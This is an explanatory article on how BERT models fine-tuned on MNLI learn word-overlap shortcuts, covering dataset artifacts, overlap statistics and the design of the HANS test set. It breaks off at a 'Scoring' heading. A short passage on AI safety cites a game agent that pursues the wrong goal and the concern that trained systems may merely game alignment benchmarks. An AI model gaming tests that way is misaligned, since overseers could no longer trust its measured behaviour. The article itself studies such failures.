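# Word-overlap and syntactic heuristics in fine-tuned natural language inference models

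## Natural language inference, fine-tuning and shortcuts

Natural language inference (NLI), also called recognizing textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Given a premise and a hypothesis, a system picks one of three labels: entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if it does neither. In the late 2010s, NLI was a standard test of language understanding in neural networks, and the networks did well. BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, labelled about 85% of unseen pairs correctly.

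A year later, researchers found that BERT and several older models labeled almost any pair an entailment when the hypothesis reused the premise's words, whether or not it followed from the premise. Such heuristics, or rules of thumb, give the right label for most of the pairs they apply to in the usual datasets, but the wrong one for some sentences that people find easy. Copies of BERT that differ only in the random numbers used in training rely on word overlap to very different degrees.

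### The task and the MNLI dataset

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, illustrate the labels with three pairs from the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference dataset (MNLI):

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | Entailment |
| You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | Contradiction |
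| okay well i live in Carrollton | I have a house in Carrollton. | Neutral |

The Carrollton pair is neutral because someone can live in a town without having a house there. These labels record what an ordinary reader would conclude, and readers differ. In one MNLI pair, the premise describes a speaker who is a lacto-vegetarian, and the hypothesis is that the speaker enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy. Most annotators labeled the pair neutral, but one labeled it entailment.

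The task appealed to researchers because it requires little besides understanding. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, which introduced MNLI, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argue that a system for translation or dialogue must also solve other hard problems, such as memory access, so its score is difficult to interpret. An NLI system only has to represent what the two sentences mean. On this view, a high NLI score is fairly direct evidence that a system represents meaning, provided that it did not reach the score by a simpler method.

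Whether a simpler method can produce the correct label depends on how the pairs were made. The premises in MNLI are existing sentences from ten genres of American English, including government reports, travel guides, telephone conversations and fiction. Williams and colleagues hired 387 crowdworkers to write the hypotheses, showing them one premise at a time and asking for three sentences about it. For the non-fiction genres, workers had to write one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. These requests determined the labels, so the three classes are equally large. The training set has 392,702 pairs, and the development and test sets have 20,000 each.

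For the development and test pairs, four more workers each chose a label, and the majority vote among these four and the writer became the official label. All five agreed on 58% of the pairs. The majority matched the writer's intended label on about 93%, which suggests that the labels are mostly sound. Any weakness of the dataset is in the sentences people tend to write for this task.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes shortcuts that crowd workers took when writing hypotheses for SNLI, a dataset that Stanford researchers built from image captions. To write an entailed hypothesis, workers often removed details of gender or number, so that a woman talking to two men became "at least three people". To write a neutral one, they often added a purpose, such as that the woman sells bamboo sticks to provide for her family. Each sentence is fine on its own,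 but when thousands of hypotheses follow the same patterns, their wording gives away the label.

Training a classifier without the premise measures how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) does this with ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT. The model reached 89.4% accuracy when trained on both sentences of each SNLI pair and 61.6% when trained on the hypothesis alone, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A hypothesis by itself cannot reveal whether an unseen premise entails it, so the extra 28 points must come from patterns in how the hypotheses are written. The paper argues that any accuracy below 61.6% probably reflects such patterns and no real inference. The experiment doesn't support that claim, because a model with access to both sentences might label the same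 pairs by comparing them. It shows only that a model can label many of the pairs correctly without the premise.

### Why a held-out test set misses this

Researchers usually check whether a model has only memorized its training data by testing it on examples kept out of training. McCoy and colleagues distinguish two things such a test might measure: in-distribution generalization, which is success on new examples from the same distribution as the training set, and out-of-distribution generalization, which is success on examples from a different distribution. "Distribution" here covers the whole process that generates the pairs, including the source texts, the instructions, and the workers and their habits.

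Workers wrote the hypotheses in MNLI's development set by the same process as those in its training set. The pairs are new, but if workers tend to write entailed hypotheses in a certain way, that tendency appears in both sets, and a model that has learned it scores well on both. High accuracy on the development set therefore rules out memorization, but it doesn't show whether the model compares meanings or responds to traces of the writing task.

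MNLI has a built-in test of transfer. Only five of its ten genres occur in the training data, and half of the development and test pairs (the "mismatched" half) come from the other five. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) report in *BERT* that the smaller version of the model scored 84.6% on the familiar genres and 83.4% on the unfamiliar ones. The small drop is good evidence that the model handles new subject matter and style, but weak evidence about whether it relies on shortcuts, because only the premises came from new sources. Crowdworkers still wrote the hypotheses, three per premise, under instructions that differed slightly between genres.

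### What BERT is and what fine-tuning changes

BERT is a neural network that turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or piece of a word. The premise and hypothesis of an NLI pair enter as a single sequence, with a special marker at the start and another between the two sentences. Each word piece starts as the sum of three learned vectors, which encode its identity, its position and the sentence it belongs to. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of information from the others, both left and right, so information from the premise and hypothesis can combine. Most experiments on overlap heuristics use BERT-base, which has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million adjustable weights.

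Older, simpler bag-of-words models produce an output that depends on which words occur, not on their order. BERT receives the order through its position vectors. If it still treats two arrangements of the same words alike, the cause cannot be a lack of word-order information in its input.

Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, Devlin and colleagues trained the network on two tasks at once, using only running text, about 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia. This stage used no NLI pairs or human labels.

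- In masked-word prediction, the procedure picks 15% of the word pieces at random and trains the network to recover them from context. Usually it replaces the chosen piece with a blank. In a fifth of the cases it substitutes a random piece or leaves the original in place, because blanks never appear in later use and the network should not depend on them.
- In next-sentence prediction, the network receives two stretches of text and has to classify the second as the real continuation of the first or as a random passage. Each happens half the time.

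Encoding whether the subject is singular or plural helps a network guess a missing verb, and encoding the sentence's topic helps it guess a missing noun. Pretraining therefore gives BERT vectors that reflect how words behave in context, but it doesn't provide a definition of entailment.

Fine-tuning supplies the task. The programmer adds a small classifier on top of the network, which reads only the final vector of the opening marker, call it $C$. The classifier holds one list of weights $W_k$ for each label $k$, which for three labels and 768 numbers makes 2,304 weights. It multiplies $C$ with each list to get a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

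$$p_k = \frac{e^{C \cdot W_k}}{\sum_j e^{C \cdot W_j}}$$

The loss for one training pair is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct label. It is close to zero when $p$ is near 1 and large when $p$ is near 0. After each batch of 32 pairs, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Devlin and colleagues go through the training set three times, which for MNLI comes to roughly 37,000 updates. Each update applies to all 110 million pretrained weights as well as the new classifier. Fine-tuning can therefore change what the lower layers compute, and it can also leave much of what pretraining stored there unused. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so two ways of computing the same probabilities get the same loss.

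### What a random seed controls

Fine-tuning starts the classifier's weights at random values drawn from a normal distribution centered at zero, and it shuffles the training pairs. A random seed is a number that fixes these random choices so that others can repeat them. Each fine-tuning run trains the same pretrained model on the same data with its own seed.

Fine-tuning runs that start from identical pretrained weights can still differ in score because of the initial weights of the added layer and the order of the training data. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured this with 2,100 runs of the larger BERT on four tasks, none of them MNLI. The randomly initialized layer made up 0.0006% of the model's weights. They gave that layer's initial weights and the data order separate seeds, ran every combination, and found that both contributed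 about equally to the spread in scores. The standard deviation between runs was 6.9 percentage points on RTE, an entailment dataset with only 2,500 training pairs, partly because some runs never learned the task. It was 0.28 points on a sentiment dataset with 67,000 training sentences.

From those figures, one would expect different runs on a dataset as large as MNLI to score very similarly. They do on MNLI's own development set, which makes their disagreement on other kinds of sentences more surprising. McCoy and colleagues documented this disagreement by fine-tuning BERT-base 100 times with the same pretrained weights and the same data, varying only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the pairs. Any difference among the 100 models must come from those two sources of randomness.

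### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that fits the training distribution but not the task. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which uses it for failures across many fields, such as an image classifier that recognizes cows by the grass under them and misses a cow on a beach. Unlike an overfitted model, which does well on its training examples but badly on held-out ones, a model that relies on a shortcut also does well on held-out examples from the same distribution, so an ordinary test does not expose it.

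Their simplest demonstration is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned to classify by position. A person would classify by shape, but at least two other rules fitted the training pictures equally well: going by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

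Collecting more pictures of the same kind would not have helped, and Geirhos and colleagues note that very large datasets still contain many opportunities for shortcuts. Text datasets contain them too. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, cites similar regularities in fact-checking and NLI data.

For AI safety, the difficulty is that good behaviour on tests does not establish what a model has learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a game-playing agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the same doubt about current systems, because it is hard to tell whether training has just taught them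 to game the benchmarks companies use to measure alignment.

A correct label on an NLI example doesn't show how the model reached it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The correct label is entailment, and a model that returns it may have worked out who paid whom, or may have found that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Suppose the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis stays the same. Annotators might disagree over whether the new pair is neutral or a contradiction, but it is certainly not an entailment. The table shows the labels that three possible rules give for the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge".

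| Rule | "The judge was paid by the actor" | "The actor was paid by the judge" |
|---|---|---|
| Work out who paid whom | Entailment | Not entailment |
| Check that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis | Entailment | Entailment |
| Treat the first noun as the payer | Not entailment | Entailment |

The rule about meaning and the rule about shared words both give the right answer on the original pair, so the reversed pair is needed to tell them apart. A bag-of-words model receives the same input for both premises, so it must give both pairs the same label and get exactly one wrong. BERT could in principle get both right, but that would not prove a general grasp of grammar, since a narrow rule about the word "by" would do as well on these two pairs. Many pairs with different constructions are needed to narrow down what a model is doing.

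Training on MNLI only weakly favours the better rule. McCoy and colleagues observe that when a heuristic often yields the correct output, the loss gives a model little incentive to learn anything deeper. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten pairs with full word overlap are entailments and that the rest share one other label. A model that uses only the overlap rule minimizes its loss by giving entailment a probability of 90%. Its average loss on these pairs is then about 0.33, compared with 1.10 for an even guess among three labels. Learning to recognize the exceptions could remove at most the remaining 0.33, and only on pairs with full overlap. If those pairs are a small part of the dataset, the average loss over the whole dataset hardly changes. In-distribution accuracy hardly changes either, which is why McCoy and colleagues built a separate test set, HANS, with thousands of pairs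 on which word overlap points to the wrong label.

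## The three overlap heuristics and why the training data reward them

A model that checks only whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis is using the broadest of three heuristics that McCoy and colleagues expected NLI models to learn. All three give the label entailment when the hypothesis repeats material from the premise. They differ in how closely it has to repeat it:

- Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis built only from words in the premise, in any order.
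- Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any contiguous string of its own words.
- Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree, the diagram that divides a sentence into phrases and those phrases into smaller ones.

| Heuristic | A pair it gets right | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The banker near the judge saw the actor." → "The banker saw the actor." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." → "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
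| Subsequence | "The artist and the student called the judge." → "The student called the judge." | "The senator near the lawyer danced." → "The lawyer danced." |
| Constituent | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran." → "The actor slept." | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." → "The actor slept." |

In "The senator near the lawyer danced", the words "the lawyer danced" are adjacent but don't form a phrase, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near" and the senator is the one who danced. So the subsequence heuristic applies but the constituent heuristic doesn't. In the sentence with "if", "the actor slept" is a complete clause, so the constituent heuristic does apply, but it fails because "if" leaves open whether the actor slept.

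Each heuristic is a special case of the one before it in the list. A complete phrase always occupies an unbroken stretch of the sentence, and any such stretch consists of the premise's own words. If $L(p)$, $S(p)$ and $C(p)$ are the sets of hypotheses that the lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent heuristics accept for a premise $p$, then

$$C(p) \subseteq S(p) \subseteq L(p)$$

A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will therefore make every mistake in the right-hand column, while one that follows only the constituent heuristic will make just the last. If a model wrongly accepts "The actor slept", any of the three heuristics could be responsible, but only the lexical overlap heuristic would lead it to accept "The lawyer visited the doctors".

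McCoy and colleagues chose these three heuristics partly because of the training data and partly because they match three kinds of network. The lexical overlap heuristic suits bag-of-words models. Recurrent networks read a sentence word by word and might favour contiguous strings, while networks that combine words along a parse tree might favour constituents.

### The counts in MNLI

McCoy and colleagues searched the MNLI training set for pairs to which each heuristic applies and counted how often the correct label was entailment. The last column follows from their counts.

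| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Accuracy where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89.2% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 94.7% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 94.5% |

The heuristics are nested, so each row includes the pairs in the rows below it. Subtracting the second row from the first leaves 884 supporting and 189 contradicting pairs in which the hypothesis skips or reorders words. The lexical overlap heuristic is weakest on these pairs, but entailment is still the right label for 82% of them, compared with only a third of all MNLI pairs.

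A standard score expresses how far such a regularity is from chance. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, use

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of pairs with a given feature that have a given label, $n$ is the number of pairs with the feature, and $p_0$ is 1/3, the share one would expect if the feature had nothing to do with the label. For full lexical overlap in MNLI, $\hat{p}$ is 0.892 and $n$ is 2,419, so $z$ is about 58. A value above 3 would already be rare by chance.

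The exceptions have very little weight in training. The 261 contradicting pairs are 0.07% of the 392,702 training pairs, so with batches of 32, one appears roughly every 47 updates. If a model already gives each label a probability equal to its share of the overlap pairs, learning every exception would lower the average loss over the whole training set by less than 0.003. If exceptions are as rare among the 9,815 development pairs from familiar genres, there are only six or seven of them, while BERT mislabels around 1,500 of those pairs.

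The number of exceptions depends on how one measures overlap. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, found 782 non-entailments with full overlap in a subset of about 66,000 MNLI pairs. Their count presumably differs from others because they split or normalized words differently, but 782 pairs are still only 0.2% of the full MNLI training set.

### How negation absorbs half the exceptions

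In 133 of the 261 contradicting pairs, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". McCoy and colleagues point out that a model can handle these pairs while keeping the lexical overlap heuristic. It only has to add a second shallow rule that chooses contradiction when the premise has a negation and the hypothesis doesn't.

That leaves 128 exceptions, or 0.03% of the training set. Together the two rules label up to 2,291 of the 2,419 overlap pairs correctly, which raises accuracy from 89.2% to 94.7%. This is an upper limit because the negation rule may mislabel some supporting pairs.

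Many other examples in MNLI could teach a model to associate negation with contradiction. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) reports that 31.5% of the hypotheses in contradiction pairs contain a word such as "not", "no" or "never", compared with 10.4% of other hypotheses.

The remaining exceptions vary, and some are of doubtful quality. One pairs "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". In another, the premise states that Enron executives were free to exercise their stock options, and the hypothesis stops after "free to exercise". A model would have to work out the sentence structure to label both correctly without memorizing them.

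### Earlier evidence

The negation rule had already appeared in a pilot study for HANS. In *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, McCoy and Linzen (2018) used verbs such as "believe", which can take either a noun phrase or a sentence as their object. "The Knights believed the story was awful" doesn't entail "The Knights believed the story", although the second sentence is a contiguous part of the first. They assembled the premises from pieces of MNLI sentences, so all the words and grammatical relations appeared in the models' training data. Of 200 candidate pairs, they kept the 88 that at least two of three crowdworkers found sensible and judged not to be entailments.

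McCoy and Linzen tested five recurrent networks with different pretraining. The networks scored between 61% and 75% on MNLI but only between 3% and 24% on the new pairs. Most of their correct answers were on premises with an irrelevant negation, such as "They heard the tapes are of no importance", paired with "They heard the tapes". Without the negation words, accuracy fell to between 0% and 3%. One network had a sentence encoder with random, untrained weights, and only its classifier was trained. It still reached 73% on MNLI, which suggests that the standard test requires little sentence structure.

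The pilot couldn't separate the heuristics because every hypothesis was a subsequence of its premise, so a model that ignored word order would have failed in the same way. The pilot also covered only one construction and had no entailment pairs. The HANS templates later added more constructions and entailment pairs.

Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) had tested word order more directly in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, using comparisons such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" as premises. In one set of 14,670 pairs, the hypothesis either repeated the premise, which makes it an entailment, or swapped the woman and the man, which makes it a contradiction. InferSent, a recurrent network trained on SNLI, labelled 84.8% of SNLI's test pairs correctly but only 50.4% of the comparisons, because it called most pairs of both kinds entailments.

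In two further sets, the hypothesis replaced "more" with "less" or inserted "not". InferSent now tended to predict contradiction, again largely regardless of who was more cheerful, and scored 50.4% and 45.2%. A single unmatched word was enough to change its answer, but swapping the two nouns usually wasn't. The network could learn the difference, since it labelled nearly all comparisons correctly once its training data included some.

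In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) examined a sample of errors by one of the best MNLI models of the time and attributed 29% to word overlap, more than to any other cause. The model had labeled some unrelated sentences with many shared words as entailments, and some entailments with few shared words as neutral. They then tested the effect of lower overlap by adding "and true is true" to every hypothesis in the MNLI development set, which changes no label but introduces words that the premise usually lacks.

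Accuracy fell by 10 to 27 points for all six models tested. The model with the best original score dropped from 74.2% to 47.2%. Wrong neutral labels rose from 33% to 39% of the models' errors to between 43% and 86%. People did much better than the models, and annotators who labelled a sample of the altered pairs agreed with the official label 91% of the time.

Naik and colleagues concluded that the models use lexical similarity as a strong signal for entailment and predict neutral without it. Another of their tests makes this less certain. They added "and true is true" five times to the premise and left the hypothesis alone, so the share of hypothesis words found in the premise couldn't fall. Accuracy still dropped by 10 to 26 points. Either the models respond to similarity in both directions, as Naik and colleagues suppose, or strange text lowers their accuracy for other reasons. The comparisons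 and the pilot study are better evidence for the lexical overlap heuristic because they change what the sentences mean while keeping the overlap complete.

### Why so few pairs are enough

The MNLI counts explain why training does little to correct an overlap heuristic, but not fully why a model would learn one, since the 2,158 supporting pairs are only 0.55% of the training set. Much of the training signal for the heuristic probably comes from pairs with partial overlap, which are far more common.

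Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues measured overlap in MNLI with the Jaccard index, the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words across both. It averages 0.33 for entailments and 0.22 for other pairs. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) trained a small classifier on the shared words, the unshared words, the Jaccard index, the presence of negation and the difference in length. It had no information about word order but reached 65.4% accuracy on MNLI, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. Some of this accuracy is legitimate, because knowing which words differ is real evidence about meaning.

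Rajaee and colleagues showed how quickly the bias develops. They tested BERT before any fine-tuning by turning NLI into a fill-in-the-blank task, in which BERT had to put "yes", "maybe" or "no" between the two sentences. On HANS it got 57.5% of the entailments and 53.1% of the non-entailments right, which is close to guessing, with little preference for either label. After fine-tuning with a sample size of 32, it got 98.3% of the entailments right but only 3.3% of the non-entailments. At that point BERT labelled only 47% of ordinary MNLI pairs correctly.

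McCoy and colleagues found that 100 random MNLI pairs contain, on average, fewer than one with full overlap. BERT must therefore have learned a tendency from partly overlapping pairs and extended it to pairs with full overlap. Rajaee and colleagues also tried training samples with equal numbers of each label at each of four levels of overlap, but this coarse balancing removed only a small part of the bias. With the largest samples, accuracy on the HANS non-entailments rose from 0.1% to 15.8%, though it varied widely between runs.

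They also fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI and tested it on SNLI pairs, which they grouped by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. The table gives the results for five of the seven groups.

| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | Accuracy on entailments | Accuracy on non-entailments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| At least 80%, but not all | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
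| Under 20%, but not zero | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% |

When the premise and hypothesis share few words, BERT shows the reverse bias and rejects many real entailments. At high overlap, accuracy on non-entailments drops abruptly, from 83% when nearly all the words match to 13% when all of them do.

A likely reason is that a single unmatched word is often enough to determine the label. In one SNLI pair, two men in wheelchairs reach for a basketball in the premise, and two women do so in the hypothesis. A model can reject entailment by comparing "men" with "women". In another pair, a young lady hugs an old man in the premise, and a young man hugs him in the hypothesis. The premise already contains the word "man", so every word in the hypothesis has a match and only the structure shows the change. On this reading, BERT learns a rule from MNLI that is closer to "choose entailment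 unless some word fails to match" than to a general preference for high overlap. That would also fit InferSent's reaction to "less" and "not".

### Whether any crowdsourced dataset would do the same

MNLI covers several genres, so McCoy and colleagues doubt that the shortage of exceptions is peculiar to one kind of text. They conjecture that any NLI dataset crowdsourced in the same way would make a model without strong built-in assumptions about grammar likely to learn the heuristics. This is plausible because annotators can easily produce an entailment by deleting details from the premise, which often leaves full overlap. They can easily produce a false sentence by changing a word or adding "not", which leaves an unmatched word. McCoy and Linzen thought it highly unlikely that untrained annotators would come up with pairs like the one about the Knights.

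SNLI, whose workers received similar instructions, partly supports the conjecture. When Dasgupta and colleagues ranked its pairs by overlap, the top 1,000 were 50.8% entailments, 40.7% neutral and 8.5% contradictions, compared with about a third each in the whole dataset. High overlap in SNLI is strong evidence against contradiction and weaker evidence for entailment. The many neutral pairs may be partly due to their measure, which counts words in both sentences. A worker who copies the premise and adds a purpose produces a neutral pair that ranks high, even though the added words rule out full overlap. As in MNLI, workers could also write a contradiction with high overlap by adding a negation. Among the top 10,000 pairs, 24.8% were contradictions, but among those with a negation, 60.0% were.

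But crowdsourcing may not be the whole cause. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) attributes the overlap signal to peculiarities in how the dataset was made, and holds that overlap should not indicate the label in real inference. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) disagrees. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" in the hypothesis with "teacher", or "paid" with "liked", removes the entailment, as do most replacements other than synonyms. Overlap is therefore close to necessary for entailment, though far from sufficient, so some correlation between the two should appear in any collection of sentence pairs.

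Word overlap does differ by label in datasets for related tasks. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues report an average Jaccard index of 0.51 for paraphrases and 0.34 for other pairs in QQP, a large set of question pairs. The gap is smaller in FEVER, where the task is to check claims against evidence. Supported claims there average 0.19 and the rest average 0.15.

Replacing crowd workers with a language model doesn't remove the problem by itself. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early text generator, to write new pairs in the style of SNLI. They then filtered out pairs with features strongly tied to a label, including overlap, sentence length and particular words, which removed about 85% of the output.

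Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5.2, to build a more recent dataset, *SEA-NLI*. The model wrote pairs about Southeast Asian culture, and native speakers checked them. The instructions forbade high overlap between a premise and its entailed hypothesis. The researchers then tested how well overlap alone predicts the label by marking pairs at the highest level of overlap as entailment, those at the middle level as contradiction and those at the lowest as neutral. Before filtering, this rule scored 56.95% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

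They next removed pairs that either a bag-of-words classifier or a strong NLI model could label correctly. Guessing from overlap still scored 54.09% on the pairs that survived the first round. It fell to 39.66% only on the "hard" set, for which GPT-5.2 had rewritten rejected pairs until both models failed on them. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the hard set has unequal numbers of each label. Across all the filtered data, average overlap was still highest for entailments, at 0.41, followed by contradictions at 0.34 and neutral pairs at 0.30.

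These figures cover partial overlap, but the conjecture is about the number of exceptions at full overlap, which none of them gives. They do make it likely that almost any NLI dataset rewards a model at least somewhat for relying on overlap. Finding out whether exceptions are as rare in other datasets as in MNLI would require a count like the one McCoy and colleagues made.

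## How the HANS test set is built and scored

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) contains many pairs of a kind that crowdworkers seldom write. McCoy and colleagues designed sentence patterns by hand, and a program filled them with words. Each of the three heuristics has ten patterns, called subcases. In five of them, the premise entails the hypothesis, so the heuristic gives the right label and the pairs are called heuristic-consistent. In the other five, the premise does not entail the hypothesis, and the pairs are called heuristic-inconsistent. Each subcase has 1,000 pairs, which makes 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 in all, half of them entailments. McCoy and colleagues also generated another 30,000 pairs from the same subcases for experiments that add HANS-like sentences to the training data.

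### From a pattern to a finished pair

The simplest subcase is the subject-object swap. Its abstract pattern, with N for a noun and V for a verb, is "The N₁ V the N₂" → "The N₂ V the N₁". In *templates.py*, the part of the generator code that holds the patterns, the premise is a row of numbered slots:

| Slot | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed words | the | any noun | any transitive verb | the | any noun | full stop |
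| Random choice | the | senators | mentioned | the | artist | full stop |

Reading the slots from left to right gives the premise, "The senators mentioned the artist." The template also specifies a second order, 3-4-2-0-1-5, which gives the hypothesis, "The artist mentioned the senators." Because the hypothesis only reuses slots from the premise, every word in it also appears in the premise. The correct label follows from the template, so nobody has to judge each pair.

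The main noun list has 16 words for people, such as "judge", "tourist" and "athlete", each in the singular and the plural. The 16 transitive verbs are all in the past tense. Their form is the same after singular and plural nouns, so the nouns can swap places without any other change to the sentence. This subcase allows at most 32 × 16 × 32 = 16,384 different pairs, and HANS contains 1,000 of them.

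Most subcases have more than one version. The prepositional phrase subcase ("behind the manager") has six, because the phrase can modify the subject or the object, and the hypothesis can combine the three nouns in different ways. The relative clause subcase ("who the tourists saw") has twelve. For each pair, the program picks a version at random and then fills its slots.

### The fifteen heuristic-inconsistent subcases

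In all fifteen subcases below, the correct label is non-entailment.

| Heuristic | Subcase | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. |
| Lexical overlap | Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. |
| Lexical overlap | Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. |
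| Lexical overlap | Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. |
| Lexical overlap | Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. |
| Subsequence | NP/S | The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. |
| Subsequence | Prepositional phrase on subject | The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. |
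| Subsequence | Relative clause on subject | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. |
| Subsequence | MV/RR | The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. |
| Subsequence | NP/Z | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. |
| Constituent | Clause inside "if" or "unless" | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. |
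| Constituent | Clause outside "if" or "unless" | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. |
| Constituent | Clause under a verb | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. |
| Constituent | Disjunction | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. |
| Constituent | Adverb | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. |

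The three abbreviations come from research on how people read. Each names two analyses of the same words, first the one readers tend to prefer and then the correct one.

- **NP/S:** As in the pilot study's sentence about the Knights, the verb can take a noun phrase (NP) or a whole sentence (S). The managers heard that the secretary resigned, and they may never have heard the secretary speak.
- **NP/Z:** A verb such as "presented" can take a noun phrase or no object at all (Z, for zero). The doctors are the ones who arrived, and the premise leaves open what the actors presented.
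- **MV/RR:** A form such as "paid" can be the main verb (MV) or belong to a reduced relative clause (RR), which is a relative clause without its "who were". Someone paid the senators in the office, and the senators danced.

Sentences of these kinds are called garden-path sentences because they lead the reader toward an analysis that a later word rules out. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, show how to remove the ambiguity by adding "that" to the NP/S sentence, a comma to the NP/Z sentence and "who was" to the MV/RR sentence. HANS leaves all of these out. Adding "that" or "who were", though not the comma, would interrupt the string of words that the hypothesis repeats, so the subsequence heuristic would no longer apply.

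In the constituent subcases, the label depends more on the meaning of one word than on sentence structure, and the heuristic-consistent half contains close counterparts with the opposite label. "Because the banker ran" implies that the banker ran, but "unless the senators ran" doesn't imply that the senators did. HANS similarly contrasts "and" with "or", "certainly" with "probably", and verbs like "remembered" and "knew" with verbs like "said" and "hoped". Passives also occur in both halves. "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", so a model that labeled every pair with a passive premise as non-entailment would fail a subcase in the heuristic-consistent half.

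### Controls

McCoy and colleagues chose a core vocabulary for HANS in which the nouns and verbs combine freely into plausible sentences. This prevents a model from rejecting a hypothesis simply because it is implausible, as it could with a pair such as "The student read the book" and "The book read the student". Where a subcase needed other words, they selected the combinations by hand. In the code, "read" and "wrote" take objects such as "poem" and "speech", and "ate" takes objects such as "salad".

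A second control concerns verbs that fit several sentence patterns. A model trained on "believed" only in sentences like "I believed the man" could hardly learn that a whole clause may follow the verb. McCoy and colleagues therefore included such verbs only if they occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each relevant pattern. The resulting lists are short, with only three verbs for NP/S in the code ("believed", "knew" and "heard").

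The third control separates the heuristics. Because the heuristics are nested, carelessly chosen examples for the subsequence heuristic might test the constituent heuristic instead. In HANS, the hypotheses in the lexical overlap subcases are never subsequences or constituents of the premise, and those in the subsequence subcases are never meant to be constituents. The table shows the expected scores on heuristic-inconsistent pairs for a model that follows one heuristic and otherwise judges correctly.

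| Heuristic the model follows | Lexical overlap pairs | Subsequence pairs | Constituent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subsequence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Constituent | 100% | 100% | 0% |

MV/RR doesn't quite fit this scheme. In "The senators paid in the office danced", the first six words form the subject, a complete noun phrase. A model that treated any complete phrase in the premise as entailed would accept them, even though they are not a clause of the premise.

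### Scoring

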